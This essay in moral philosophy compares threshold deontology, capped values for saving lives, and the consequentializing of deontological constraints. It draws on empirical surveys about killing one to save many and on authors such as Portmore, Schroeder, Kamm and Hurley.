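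One reply is that the exact weight given to killing matters less than the exact value of a risk threshold. If 0.05 is the limit on the chance of killing someone innocent, a risk of 0.051 is wrong however many lives you could save, so a tiny change in the threshold can mean thousands more deaths. If killing one person has the weight of 1,000 deaths, killing one to save 999 is worse than refraining by the equivalent of a single death. If the correct weight is 990, refraining is a mistake, but only a small one.

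The theorist can also deny that the weight is exact, since Lazar asks only that reasons be roughly comparable. The theorist might say that a killing is as bad as somewhere between 500 and 5,000 deaths. It would then be clearly wrong to kill one person to save 100, clearly right to kill one to save a million, and unclear whether it is right to kill one to save 2,000. Many ordinary judgments are similarly imprecise. Most people could not say exactly how much pain justifies taking a drug that might damage the liver, but they know that a mild headache does not and that agony does.

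Finally, she can treat the number as a summary of verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, decision theorists often start with facts about which options are permissible and then prove that some set of numbers fits them. If a value of −1,000 for killing is derived from the verdicts in this way, it is no more arbitrary than they are. This reply is less useful to a consequentialist who claims that killing is wrong because it is so bad. She needs the badness to explain the verdicts, so she can't also derive the badness from them.

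Rejecting finite weights does not get rid of arbitrary numbers, either. The theorist with a cap has to choose two of them.

### A cap on the value of saving lives

The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the cap to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) and Black (2020). In the version applied to the skiers, each further group of ten lives was worth half as much as the group before.

The value can also fall more slowly. Suppose that saving one life is worth 1 and that each further life is worth 99 per cent as much as the one before. Saving n lives is then worth

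100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ),

which gets closer and closer to 100 but never reaches it. If a killing costs 1,000, the highest risk that any number of lives can justify is again just under 10 per cent. The table gives the highest risk of killing one person that each theory allows, if refraining carries no risk of killing.

| People you could save | Lexical pair | Killing as bad as 1,000 deaths | Killing costs 1,000, lives capped at 100 |
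|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.5% | 0.49% |
| 100 | None | 10% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | None | 100% | Just under 10% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 100% | Just under 10% |

For small numbers, the cap gives almost the same verdicts as the finite weight. For large numbers, it gives an absolutist the constraint she wants, one that no amount of good can override, without forbidding her to drive. She can also make some constraints stricter than others. If breaking a particular promise has a disvalue of 200, no number of lives could justify breaking it for certain, but enough lives could justify taking up to a 50 per cent risk of breaking it. In Barrington's example of a much stricter rule, a violation has a disvalue of 10 million and the value of other goods is capped at 1,000, so nobody may take a risk of violation above one in 10,000.

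This theory treats lives very strangely when many are at stake. On the formula above, the 1,001st life you save is worth about one 23,000th as much as the first. Suppose a flood threatens a million people. You can certainly save 1,000 of them, chosen at random, or you can try a plan with a 99.9 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 0.1 per cent chance of saving nobody. The certain rescue is worth 99.996 and the plan is worth 99.9, so the theory requires the certain rescue. Each of the million people then has one chance in a thousand of surviving instead of 999 in a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this kind of extreme risk aversion among the drawbacks of capped value, along with possible conflicts with the principle that we should choose an option if it is better for each person, given the risks.

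It also mentions the opposite fault near the bottom of the scale. If the theorist puts the same cap on the badness of deaths, 1,000 certain deaths are worth −99.996, while a 99.9 per cent chance of a million deaths is worth −99.9. The theory then requires choosing the risk to a million people for the sake of a 0.1 per cent chance that nobody dies.

### When the last life is worth less than a dollar

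Barrington shows how the cap can distort ordinary choices. Gary runs a charity whose plan to save five million people needs only his approval, so he will save them by going to work. He can drive his usual car or one that removes carbon from the air, which would save one more life and cost him one more dollar. Suppose that one dollar is worth 1, that the first life saved is worth a million, and that all lives together can never be worth more than five million. After the first life, less than four million is left to share among the other 4,999,999, an average of under 0.80 each. The extra life comes last, so it is worth less than that, and Gary should drive his usual car to keep the dollar.

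A defender could apply the cap only to the difference between two acts. Both cars get Gary to work, so the five million lives would drop out, and the extra life would be worth a million. But such rankings can go around in a circle. Suppose the earlier formula has a cap of 100, and you can do nothing, take a 6 per cent risk of killing someone to save 100 people, or take a 12 per cent risk to save 200. Saving 100 people adds 63 and a 6 per cent risk subtracts 60, so the smaller rescue beats doing nothing. The larger rescue beats the smaller one in the same way, since it saves another 100 people for another 6 per cent risk. But compared directly with doing nothing, the larger rescue adds 87 and subtracts 120, so doing nothing is better.

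The trouble with Gary's dollar is a failure of separability, the principle that when we compare two options we may ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect. Separability is attractive because it would be odd to have to find out how the ancient Egyptians fared before deciding whom to help today. Barrington proves that, given some modest assumptions, anyone who thinks that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another must reject it. He adapts a case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in a television station and is suffering painful electric shocks. To free him, you would have to interrupt a World Cup match that a million people are watching. Scanlon thinks that no number of viewers could justify leaving him there. Barrington then varies the case so that you can free Jones only if the lock on his door happens to be broken, and argues as follows:

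1. If the chance that the lock is broken is low enough, it is better to let the million people watch.
2. By separability, the same is true of a second station with its own trapped worker and its own million viewers, whatever you do about Jones, and of any number of further stations.
3. So it is better to leave every match running than to interrupt them all.
4. With enough stations, interrupting them all is almost certain to free several workers, which is better than being sure of freeing one.
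5. So it is better to leave every match running than to be sure of freeing one worker.

The conclusion is that the enjoyment of enough viewers outweighs one worker's agony. A lexical theorist rejects the first step. A theorist who caps the total value of enjoyment has to reject the second, and say that a million people's enjoyment in one city counts for less because other cities are watching too. Someone who ignores very small probabilities rejects the third. Anyone who gives the worker's pain a finite weight can accept the whole argument, though many people find its conclusion hard to believe.

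### Which earlier good deeds count?

If later benefits count for less, the theorist must also say when the counting starts. Lee-Stronach illustrates the problem with a donor who has $1,000 to give. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing any number of headaches is worth less than that. One charity cures headaches, and $1,000 will cure enough of them to be worth about 5. The other hands out mosquito nets, nearly all of them defective, so $1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of saving a life and an expected value of 0.1. The donor should therefore give to the headache charity. Then she receives another $1,000. If the headaches she has already cured count, curing more adds only about 0.001, and she should now buy nets. If they don't count, curing more is worth about 5 again, and she should give to the headache charity.

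Both policies have uncomfortable implications. If the count restarts with every act, the donor does more good by giving in monthly installments than by giving the same sum at once, even though the same headaches are cured. If the count never restarts, then on a theory that assigns value to states of the world, the value of an aspirin today depends on how many headaches people have cured throughout history.

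Lee-Stronach proposes that the cap should depend on whose claims are in competition. He borrows Alex Voorhoeve's principle that we should disregard a claim if it is too minor to compete with someone else's much stronger one. A headache is too minor to compete with a life, so headaches have a cap whenever the donor could use the same resources to save a life. If the only other option is to cure hangnails, there is no cap. Earlier gifts count toward the cap if they were made at the expense of the person who still needs a net, because she can complain of repeated neglect. If a different person now needs the net, the count restarts.

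This helps with Gary if he is weighing only a dollar against the extra life. The value of lives should then have no cap, and he should spend the dollar. But either car might also kill a pedestrian. If that possibility is enough to bring in the duty not to kill, the cap applies again and the absurd result follows.

### From a headache to a death by small steps

Lee-Stronach also considers a challenge to absolute priority that he calls the Spectrum Problem. Many people think that curing mild headaches, however many, could never outweigh saving a life. But it also seems that curing enough migraines, say 1,000, could outweigh saving a life, and that curing enough mild headaches, say 10 billion, could outweigh curing 1,000 migraines. If "outweighs" is transitive, curing 10 billion mild headaches outweighs saving a life. Larry Temkin has used chains of this kind to argue that transitivity fails,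 but most philosophers are reluctant to give it up.

A believer in priority may answer that migraines and headaches are too different to compare in this way. The critic then adds more steps, from pain that makes life not worth living down to a slight ache, each barely milder than the last. At some point, the believer must say that one pain matters more than any number of pains that are almost exactly as bad.

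An absolute constraint against killing faces a similar chain of cases. If you may not kill one person to save a million, may you put him in a coma for the rest of his life, or for 50 years, or for 49? An absolutist who permits any of these has to say how severe an injury must be before no number of lives could justify it. She can reply that killing is a distinct kind of act, so the line between killing and causing a coma is not arbitrary. But a permanent coma is about as bad for the victim as death, so it is hard to see why killing him should be infinitely worse than putting him in one.

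Voorhoeve first eliminates the headaches, because they are too minor to be weighed against a life, and then compares the migraines with the life. The migraines outweigh it. Johanna Privitera objects that this is unfair to the people with headaches, whose claims would have outweighed the migraines. Lee-Stronach points out that the result also depends on the order of comparison. If the headaches are compared with the migraines first, the headaches outweigh them, but the life then takes priority over the headaches.

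Lee-Stronach would compare all three at once. Because a life is at stake, he caps the total weight of headaches below the value of a life, but he sets no cap on migraines or lives. Each option then has a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. The argument's claim that enough headaches outweigh the migraines no longer holds when a life is also at stake. In his illustration, the life also outweighs the 1,000 migraines, although the argument assumed the reverse. Since migraines have no cap, a larger number of them would still outweigh the life.

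This avoids the contradiction, but only by letting the value of curing a headache depend on what else you could do. Suppose you can save a life, cure a million migraines, or cure a large number of headaches, and that curing the migraines outweighs saving the life. With all three options open, you should cure the migraines, because curing the headaches can't be worth more than saving the life. If you then lose the option of saving the life, the cap on the headaches disappears, and with enough of them you should cure the headaches instead. It is odd that losing an option you weren't going to take should change your choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the principle that rules this out contraction consistency, and presents it as one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. The critic's series of almost identical pains also remains a problem, since the theorist has to stop imposing a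 cap somewhere along it.

### What people say about killing one to save a hundred

Psychologists have mostly asked people about killing one person to save five. The answers can't separate consequentialists, who say yes, and absolutists, who say no, from threshold deontologists, who could say either depending on their threshold. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, varied the numbers in four studies. Participants rated how confident they were that an agent should act, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). The researchers counted any rating above zero as a judgment that he should act.

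In the first study, 110 people each read one version of a story in which Harry could save others from a terrorist attack, but only through a plan that would or might kill bystanders.

| Harry's plan | Expected lives saved per life ended | Mean rating | Would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
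| Take a 2% risk of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.04 | 82% |

If everyone were either a simple consequentialist, who would always act, or an absolutist, who never would, the share of votes to act would be about the same in the first three rows. The large rise suggests that many people think saving enough lives can justify a killing, even short of a catastrophe.

The second study tested whether people care about the ratio of lives saved to lives ended or about the difference between them. It compared killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. In an abstract version with 135 participants, the mean ratings were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27. A second version, with 129 participants, gave more detail. Someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house, and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. The mean ratings were 2.00, 2.30 and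 1.85. The differences were not statistically significant in either version, although the samples were large enough to detect only medium or large effects.

A constant finite weight predicts this pattern, because it makes only the ratio of people killed to people saved matter. A low cap does not, because if later lives counted for much less, killing 100 to save 200 should have seemed worse than killing 1 to save 2.

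The third study, with 616 participants, kept the missile and varied the risk to the people in the field. At ratios of 1.25, 2 and 5, 72, 74 and 88 per cent of participants would act. Whether Bob was certain to kill one person or had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 made no significant difference. A theory that multiplies the badness of a killing by its probability would predict this.

The fourth study, with 603 participants, made the killing certain and varied the chance that the missile would hit anyone. When the missile was certain to kill five, 72 per cent would have killed four to stop it. When it had a 1 per cent chance of killing 500, only 27 per cent would have done so, so people did not follow expected value, which was the same in both cases. This result fits a cap better than the second study does, since on a capped scale a small chance of saving 500 people is worth less than saving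 five for certain. But people may instead have been responding to the 99 per cent chance that Bob's victims would die for nothing.

### Whether the answers reveal a weight

Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that their participants' judgments fit threshold deontology. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, an overlapping team, add that the results do not fit a consequentialism that treats killings as much worse than other deaths. Participants had to choose between killing one person and allowing others to be killed. If every killing is equally terrible, killing one is better than allowing either two or five killings, so participants' judgments should not depend on how many others would be killed.

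This objection succeeds against agent-neutral weights, for the reason the Mafia case showed, but not against agent-relative ones. If Harry's own killing is m times as bad from his point of view as a killing by terrorists, he should act only when he can save more than m people for each one he kills. Differences between people in the value of m would produce the steady rise in the first study. The objection also applies better to the terrorist cases than to the missile cases, where the deaths in the house would be accidents.

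Nelkin and colleagues report other experiments that are harder to explain with any constant weight. Participants thought that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0 to 25 per cent to save two people, but not from 75 to 100 per cent. Both choices add one expected death. When they had to choose between raising the risk from 0 to 95 per cent and raising it from 95 to 100 per cent, they showed no significant preference, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2. People seem to attach special importance to making a death certain, which multiplying by a constant weight cannot account for.

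The studies also imply different weights. In the abstract story, half the participants would kill one person to save two, which suggests a typical weight of about 2. In the missile case, 80 per cent would do so, which suggests a weight below 2 for most people. In Mikhail's survey, 92 per cent thought it wrong to cut up one patient to save five, so the weight there would have to be above 5. The differences probably reflect how the victim dies as much as how many people survive, which again suggests that no single weight fits every killing.

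Ryazanov and colleagues treat majority opinion about whether an act is permissible as evidence to be weighed against the plausibility of general principles, not as proof. Their findings count against the claim that common sense supports an absolute constraint, since four-fifths of those asked would let Harry kill one person to save 100. The other fifth may be absolutists, or may have a threshold above 100. Because no version offered to save more than 200 people for certain, we can't tell from the answers whether someone thinks that enough lives would justify any killing or has a cap that starts to matter only when thousands are in danger.

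## Two theories that forbid the same acts for different reasons

The ratings in those studies show what people thought Harry and Bob should do, but two people could give the same rating in every case for different reasons. Imagine that Katrin, a Kantian, thinks the surgeon may not operate because he would be treating the young man as a mere means. Conrad, a consequentialist, gives infinite disvalue to whatever Katrin forbids. Suppose he has also solved the problems of ties and tiny risks, so that he and Katrin agree about every act that anyone could perform. Philosophers call such theories extensionally equivalent.

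*Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay on an internet forum, gives a recipe for theories like Conrad's, which is to work out what the world would look like if you followed some other theory and then act to bring that world about. The essay compares this to defining an animal with kidneys as an animal with a spine. If every animal with one also has the other, the definition picks out the right animals but misses the point, because having kidneys has nothing to do with having a spine.

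Katrin and Conrad are closer than this comparison suggests, because they agree about every possible case, whereas there could have been an animal with a spine and no kidneys. Triangles are a better parallel. Every possible triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, yet having equal sides is not the same thing as having equal angles.

We can test whether two such theories differ by asking what their holders would have to conclude if they changed another of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this test to someone who thinks that right acts are those that accord with God's will. If he became convinced that God wills us to torture children, he would have to call it right, whereas a consequentialist would not have to. Similarly, if Conrad came to believe that a killing is no worse than any other death, he would have to let the surgeon operate.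 Katrin would not have to, because she never appealed to how bad killings are.

Katrin and Conrad also describe some acts differently. S. Andrew Schroeder discusses acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, or a lawyer tricking a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. Katrin can say that the lawyer acted wrongly and that the world is better for it. Conrad can't say this, because on his theory a wrong act always has a worse outcome than some alternative.

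So they still seem to disagree, but Conrad might try to win Katrin over by arguing that his theory is more attractive than hers, that it is really the same theory, or that it is more useful. Schroeder calls these the intuitive, assimilation and pragmatic arguments for consequentializing, and complains that philosophers on both sides have failed to distinguish them. The first two are incompatible, since if Katrin and Conrad hold the same theory, his version can't be more attractive.

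### Whether Conrad's theory is more attractive

The intuitive argument is Portmore's. Consequentialism has an attractive structure and unattractive verdicts, while its rivals have attractive verdicts and a less attractive structure. Conrad's theory is supposed to combine the best of both. Schroeder points out that this requires three things to be true:

- The Compelling Idea, that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, really is compelling.
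- A theory like Conrad's preserves it.
- Katrin loses nothing equally compelling by going over to Conrad's theory.

Schroeder grants the first claim, leaves the second to others, and denies that committed deontologists have any reason to accept the third. Moral theories give reasons for their verdicts, and people find some of those reasons attractive in themselves. A contractualist, who bases right and wrong on what people could agree to, may find the Compelling Idea attractive but find agreement more so. Katrin may likewise be more attracted to respect for persons. It is hard to see how anyone could argue her out of this, so Schroeder thinks the intuitive argument will remain a helpful suggestion.

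That seems right, but it gives neither side an advantage. If Conrad finds the Compelling Idea more attractive than respect for persons, Katrin can't argue him out of that either. She needs a reason to think his theory fails by its own standards.

### Whether they hold the same theory

James Dreier thinks that theories like Katrin's and Conrad's are "notational variants" of each other. On his view, all that matters in a moral theory is which acts it permits, requires and forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the idea with temperature. Someone who says water boils at 100 degrees Celsius does not disagree with someone who says it boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

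Dreier starts from Rawls's view that equality does not make an outcome good, though it helps make the act that produces it right. Suppose you agree with Rawls and I call equality good, but we give it exactly the same role in every decision. Dreier thinks we would soon realize that we were only using words differently.

To extend this to goodness in general, he borrows a doubt from Foot. She thought consequentialism is compelling because of a simple idea, that nobody should ever prefer the worse of two states of affairs. But she doubted that we have any idea of a good state of affairs before we have a moral theory. As Voorhoeve explains in a chapter on her work, she was wary of assuming that a question like "How good is this state of affairs?" makes sense, and she went back to using "good state of affairs" in its everyday sense, for what a benevolent person should want. For Foot, the best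 outcome is the one such a person should want among the outcomes of acts that justice permits. If she is right, the surgeon's duty doesn't stop him from bringing about the best outcome, because justice rules out the operation before any outcomes are compared.

Foot used this doubt to make consequentialism less compelling. Dreier uses it to argue that everyone is a consequentialist, though he admits that Foot might not accept his version. If we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose, then to call an outcome best is just to say that we should choose it. Every moral theory then tells people to bring about the best outcome.

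Schroeder replies that many deontologists have a narrower idea of goodness than this. His example is a theory Nozick imagined, which tells agents to maximize the total happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss. The constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, without degrees or trade-offs. So, unlike you and me in the case of equality, someone who holds this theory has a good reason to call happiness good and describe the constraint in other words.

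Most deontologists let constraints give way to prevent a catastrophe, which might suggest that constraints come in degrees too. But Kamm has a way of keeping them all-or-nothing. If you may kill someone only to save at least 50 people, she would say that each person has an absolute right not to be killed to save fewer than 50.

An example from Frank Jackson raises another problem for Dreier. Wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, and dreadful things will happen if I raise only the left. I can raise both, but if I raise my left arm, I will not in fact raise my right. Raising my left arm would therefore have a dreadful outcome. Some theorists still say that I ought to raise it, since raising it is part of the best thing I can do. They may be mistaken, but they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if "ought to be done" and "has the best outcome" meant the same thing.

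Even if Dreier were right, Conrad would gain little. If "best" means "to be chosen", the Compelling Idea becomes the truism that you may do what you should choose. Katrin accepted that all along. Dreier also agrees that if every theory is a version of consequentialism, every theory is a version of deontology too. Consequentialism could then forbid whatever deontology forbids, but only because "consequentialism" would no longer name a view that anyone could reject.

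### Whether Conrad's version is more useful

Conrad could instead make the modest claim that Katrin's theory may be the true one, but is easier to work with when restated as a ranking of outcomes. Lazar describes his interest in consequentializing as "purely instrumental", since it lets him apply decision theory to a deontological view. Colyvan, Cox and Steele have a similar aim, and Martin Peterson adds that a shared vocabulary would help rival theorists understand each other.

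Schroeder doubts most of the promised benefits. Philosophers already discuss the difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative theories, for example, without restating deontology as a ranking of outcomes. Some of the questions this restatement raises may also be bad ones. Colyvan and colleagues ask how a deontologist would rank an act that has an even chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. A Kantian may answer that she evaluates the agent's maxim, the principle on which he acts, rather than the act's possible outcomes, and that a maxim is either permissible or not. Tenenbaum similarly rejects multiplying wrongness by probability.

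But the doctor with the three drugs still has to choose one, and the lexical lists give an absolutist a reason to choose the safest. If Katrin refuses to rank risks at all, she needs another way to advise the doctor. Schroeder thinks Lazar's limited use of the method, to extend a deontological theory to uncertain cases, is more promising than the general claim.

His deeper worry is that a common language isn't neutral. Moral dilemmas are easy to state in ordinary terms but awkward to express as a ranking of outcomes, so anyone who thinks in rankings will find them exotic. His example is cost-effectiveness analysis in health economics, which in its simplest form adds up health benefits without regard to who gets them. Economists know how to add a concern for fair distribution, but they rarely do. Christopher Murray, discussing a standard measure of the burden of disease in 1996, proposed adjusting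 it only for values on which people agree after deliberation. He left out distribution because he found the evidence about it too mixed, although he also cited much evidence that most people care about it. The plain sum remains the default, and officials who rely on it often don't realize what it omits.

The pragmatic argument doesn't challenge Katrin's theory. Colyvan and colleagues accept that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons. Conrad can use the model to work out what Katrin ought to do, but neither of them can use it to learn why she ought to do it.

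### Bad because it is wrong, or wrong because it is bad

Conrad wants to say why. He claims that the operation is wrong because its outcome is worse, and Katrin can question him step by step:

1. Why is it wrong to operate? Because the outcome of operating is worse.
2. Why is it worse, when four more people survive? Because it includes a killing, and a killing is infinitely bad.
3. Why is a killing infinitely bad, when a death from disease is not?

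If Conrad answers that killing the young man is so bad because it is wrong, his explanation is circular, since he has already said that the killing is wrong because it is so bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, E. F. Carritt made an early version of this objection in 1928, as did Ross in 1939. They argued that even if a broken promise is bad, it is bad only because breaking a promise is wrong.

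The objection matters because much of consequentialism's appeal lies in what it explains. S. Andrew Schroeder writes in *You Don’t Have to Do What’s Best!* (2010) that once a consequentialist has justified her claims about what is good, she gets her claims about what is right "for free". She loses this advantage if her claims about what is good rest on claims about what is right.

The easiest way to build Conrad's ranking is circular. The theorist takes each act that Katrin permits and ranks its outcome above those of the alternatives she forbids. This always works if Katrin's verdicts have the right structure, but the ranking then depends on the verdicts. So do the ones and zeros that show how Oddie and Milne's theorem works in a single choice. Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, calls this kind of ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel", since it matches the verdicts but doesn't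 help explain them.

Conrad might say instead that the killing is bad because it violates the young man's right to life. But if that right makes the act wrong whatever its outcome, the right already explains why the killing is wrong. Hurley makes this objection to consequentialists who use one ranking of outcomes for everybody. Suppose that each person has a claim not to be used, even to bring about the best outcome overall. We can agree that violating such claims is bad, and even that fewer violations are better than more. But anyone who counts these violations as bad accepts that the claims exist, and so accepts that it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome.

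### Describing the killing without moral terms

Conrad can break the circle by attaching the disvalue to something he can describe without calling it wrong. Portmore comes close when he defines murder, for his own purposes, as deliberately doing something that causes lethal harm to an innocent person without their consent, when this isn't necessary to protect others from that person. He counts a person as innocent if they have not yet committed any offense.

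In the trolley problem, the bystander who diverts the trolley deliberately does something that kills an innocent workman, so his act fits the definition as well as the surgeon's does. Conrad has to keep narrowing the definition until it covers only the killings that Katrin forbids. He probably couldn't do this without consulting her verdicts, but a ranking he discovers by using them could still be true independently of them. Similarly, a chemist may first identify acids by their taste and later explain the taste by the acid. So the difficulty of finding the right definition doesn't prove that the explanation is circular.

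But a killing would then have to be bad in itself, with no further reason. Every explanation stops somewhere, and Katrin's stops at the respect we owe to persons, while Conrad's has to stop at a peculiar kind of badness. This badness must be infinitely greater than that of a death, and far greater from the killer's point of view than from anyone else's, or Conrad's theory will require you to kill one person to stop five killings by the Mafia. It may also have to be greater today than tomorrow to forbid the repentant bomber from killing. Katrin can explain why her rule has these features, since it is about how each of us should treat the people in front of us. Conrad has to accept them as basic facts about value.

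Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that this badness also undermines Conrad's reason for being a consequentialist. He thinks the Compelling Idea gets its appeal from a view he calls Action as Production, on which to act just is to aim at producing an outcome. If that is all an action is, only its outcome could make it wrong. Mill inferred from the claim that all action is for the sake of some end that rules of action must take their character from that end. Thomson, who was not a consequentialist, wrote that there seemed to be "nothing else" besides an action's outcome that could determine whether to do it.

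Muñoz then describes a villain who can make people disappear at will, without moving a muscle. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and he can save them only by making a sixth person disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one. If he saves the five, the result is the same in both cases, with five people left and one gone. Yet deontologists say he killed the sixth person in the first case and let him die in the second, and that only the killing was wrong. If action is production, the two acts don't differ, so one can't be worse than the other.

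Conrad will answer that the outcome includes the act, and that one outcome contains a killing while the other does not. Muñoz replies that this assumes what Conrad needs to explain. The outcomes can differ in this way only if the acts already differ, and by hypothesis their effects don't make them differ. The difference lies in the situation in which the villain acted, since in one case the sixth person was already under threat. But anyone who lets the situation make a moral difference has accepted that acts can be right or wrong as responses to how things stand, as when we keep a promise because we made it. It can then no longer seem obvious to them that only outcomes count. Belief is a response to evidence, so a despot who offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 gives you no reason to think it true. If actions are partly responses too, we should not be surprised if it is sometimes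 wrong to do what has the best results.

Conrad can resist by giving up the word "production". He could say that we choose between whole possible histories, and that we care about how people come to die as well as how many do. I may want to avoid a history in which I make someone disappear, although nobody could tell from the aftermath. This answers the charge that he can't tell the villain's two acts apart, but it replaces the appealing thought that only results matter with a claim about what we should prefer, which he then has to defend.

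### What an agent ought to prefer

Conrad's other way to avoid the circularity is to rank one outcome above another if the agent ought to prefer it. This ranking doesn't come from verdicts about acts, because what I should prefer can differ from what someone should do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. If my child is in the smaller group, I ought to hope that Sergio rescues that group, even if he ought to rescue the larger one.

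Portmore builds his theory by starting with our judgments about what agents should prefer and what they should do, then revising each in light of the other until they fit. This is more honest than deriving the ranking of outcomes from the verdicts about acts, but it doesn't guarantee that Conrad will agree with Katrin. Suppose she thinks a father ought to turn his guilty daughter in to the police, but it seems clear that he should prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. Conrad would have to reject one of these judgments, and it may be Katrin's.

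Making value relative to the agent also changes what consequentialism claims. Mark Schroeder's *Not So Promising After All* (2006) argued that Portmore's early version did not preserve the Compelling Idea, that we may always bring about what is best. His *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* (2007) objected to theories that tell each agent to bring about what is good relative to her. Suppose that you refuse to kill the sixth stranger and the Mafia kill five. The outcome isn't better overall, since four more people die, and it need not be better for you, as you may feel dreadful about it for years. Schroeder understands "good" and "good for", but when others speak of "good relative to", he writes, in a passage that Hurley quotes, "This is where I get lost." If we don't know what the phrase means, we can hardly find it compelling that we may always bring about what is best relative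 to us.

*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* offers one interpretation, that something is good relative to a person if it is good from that person's point of view, but it leaves open what else relative goodness involves. Portmore drops "good" and speaks directly about what the agent ought to prefer. This meets the complaint about meaning, since everyone understands why a mother should prefer her own child's safety. But consequentialism's appeal now has to rest on the idea that you may always bring about the outcome you ought to prefer, and Katrin can accept that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Benjamin Sachs argued in 2010 that any ranking that lets a consequentialist match a deontologist's verdicts also lets the deontologist say that people may always do what leads to the outcome they should prefer.

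Katrin and Conrad differ in the order of explanation. Katrin can say that because killing would be wrong, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill. Conrad must say that killing would be wrong because you ought to prefer that outcome. He then has to justify the preference without appealing to wrongness. Consequentialists who take this route usually appeal to each person's special responsibility for their own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this by saying that you should blame yourself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs. But we blame people for what we think they did wrong, so if the preference rests on what you would deserve blame for, it still depends on wrongness.

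### Turning the method around

Hurley shows that consequentialists and deontologists can each restate the other's theory in their own terms. A consequentializer takes whatever a deontologist thinks makes acts right or wrong and says that it makes outcomes better or worse. A deontologizer takes whatever a consequentialist thinks makes outcomes better or worse and says that it gives people good or bad reasons for acting. For example, egoists think that you ought to bring about the best outcome for yourself. The deontologized egoist thinks that you ought to perform the best action, the one with the strongest reasons in its favor, and that the strongest reasons always concern your own interests. Restating a theory in this way doesn't change its verdicts, so the fact that it can be done doesn't count in favor of either side.

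Hurley also thinks that the Compelling Idea runs two ideas together. One is that you may always perform the best action, which is very hard to deny. The other is that you may always bring about the best outcome, which is much easier to deny. Katrin thinks that the best thing the surgeon can do is to refrain, although it would be a better outcome if the five survived. This makes sense of her concern with her own conduct. It would be odd to care so much about who commits a murder if murder were only a bad thing to happen, but if it is a bad thing to do, each person has a reason not to do it.

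This answers the intuitive argument but doesn't give Katrin one of her own. As Hurley acknowledges, the claim that we should do what the best reasons support is very thin. Conrad accepts it too, but he thinks the best reasons always come from outcomes. If Katrin says the surgeon has decisive reasons not to operate, she still has to say what they are.

Kamm offers a more substantial account, which bases constraints on the inviolability of persons, the status of someone whom others may not permissibly treat in certain ways. S. Andrew Schroeder explains that our actions can't affect this status. If the Mafia murder five people, they don't make their victims any less inviolable, because it was still impermissible to murder them. So if you kill the sixth stranger, you reduce the number of violations without protecting anyone's status. Conrad can give violations any disvalue, even an infinite one,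 but counting violations is not the same as recognizing that people are inviolable.

On Kamm's account, it makes sense to refuse to minimize violations. If morality permitted you to kill one person to stop five killings, all six people could permissibly be killed for such a purpose, and so everyone would have a lower status. But we do not have the higher status just because it would be good to have. Kamm's account describes what a constraint would express if there were one, but Katrin still needs a reason to believe that persons have this higher status.

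### Kantsequentialism

Portmore thinks that Conrad can take over most of what Katrin says about persons. He combines a consequentialist account of right action with a Kantian account of value, and calls the result Kantsequentialism. On this view, persons are ends in themselves. They have a value that we should respect where it exists, not produce as much of as possible, and so it would be wrong to kill one person in order to bring several happier people into existence. The constraint follows in five steps:

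1. Persons have a kind of value that calls for respect.
2. It is therefore right to respect them.
3. If you respect them, you will have as one of your ends not to treat them as mere means.
4. You therefore ought, other things being equal, to prefer an outcome in which you don't treat someone as a mere means to one in which you do.
5. Treating someone as a mere means is therefore wrong when some alternative has an outcome you ought to prefer.

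This avoids the circle. Steps 2 and 3 concern the rightness of attitudes and ends, and step 5 concerns the rightness of acts. The ranking of outcomes depends on the first kind of rightness and explains the second. Katrin may object that a theory that begins with respect for persons is simply Kantian. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore replies that we should classify a theory by the feature it says makes acts right, not by what ultimately explains why acts have that feature. His example is the theologian William Paley, who thought that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills us to maximize happiness. For Paley, goodness is the ultimate explanation, but God's will is what makes acts right. Similarly, according to Kantsequentialism, an act is right because no alternative has an outcome the agent ought to prefer, and the value of persons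 explains why the agent ought to prefer some outcomes to others.

Stephen Emet, in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, and Christopher Howard both argue that consequentialists can't explain constraints properly. Howard argues that the reason not to kill comes from the victim, so it can't come from the killer's preferences, which would be a self-indulgent wish to keep his own hands clean. Portmore answers that the reason can come from a preference that itself comes from the victim.

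He also denies that the preference is about keeping your own hands clean. Suppose you have given Valentino two doses of poison, each enough to kill, and Yasmin has given one such dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then get two doses of antidote, each of which cancels one dose of poison. If you cared most about not being a murderer, you would give both to Valentino. Kantsequentialism lets you save Vladimir and Vasily instead, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and can't undo it, so all you can still affect is how many people die.

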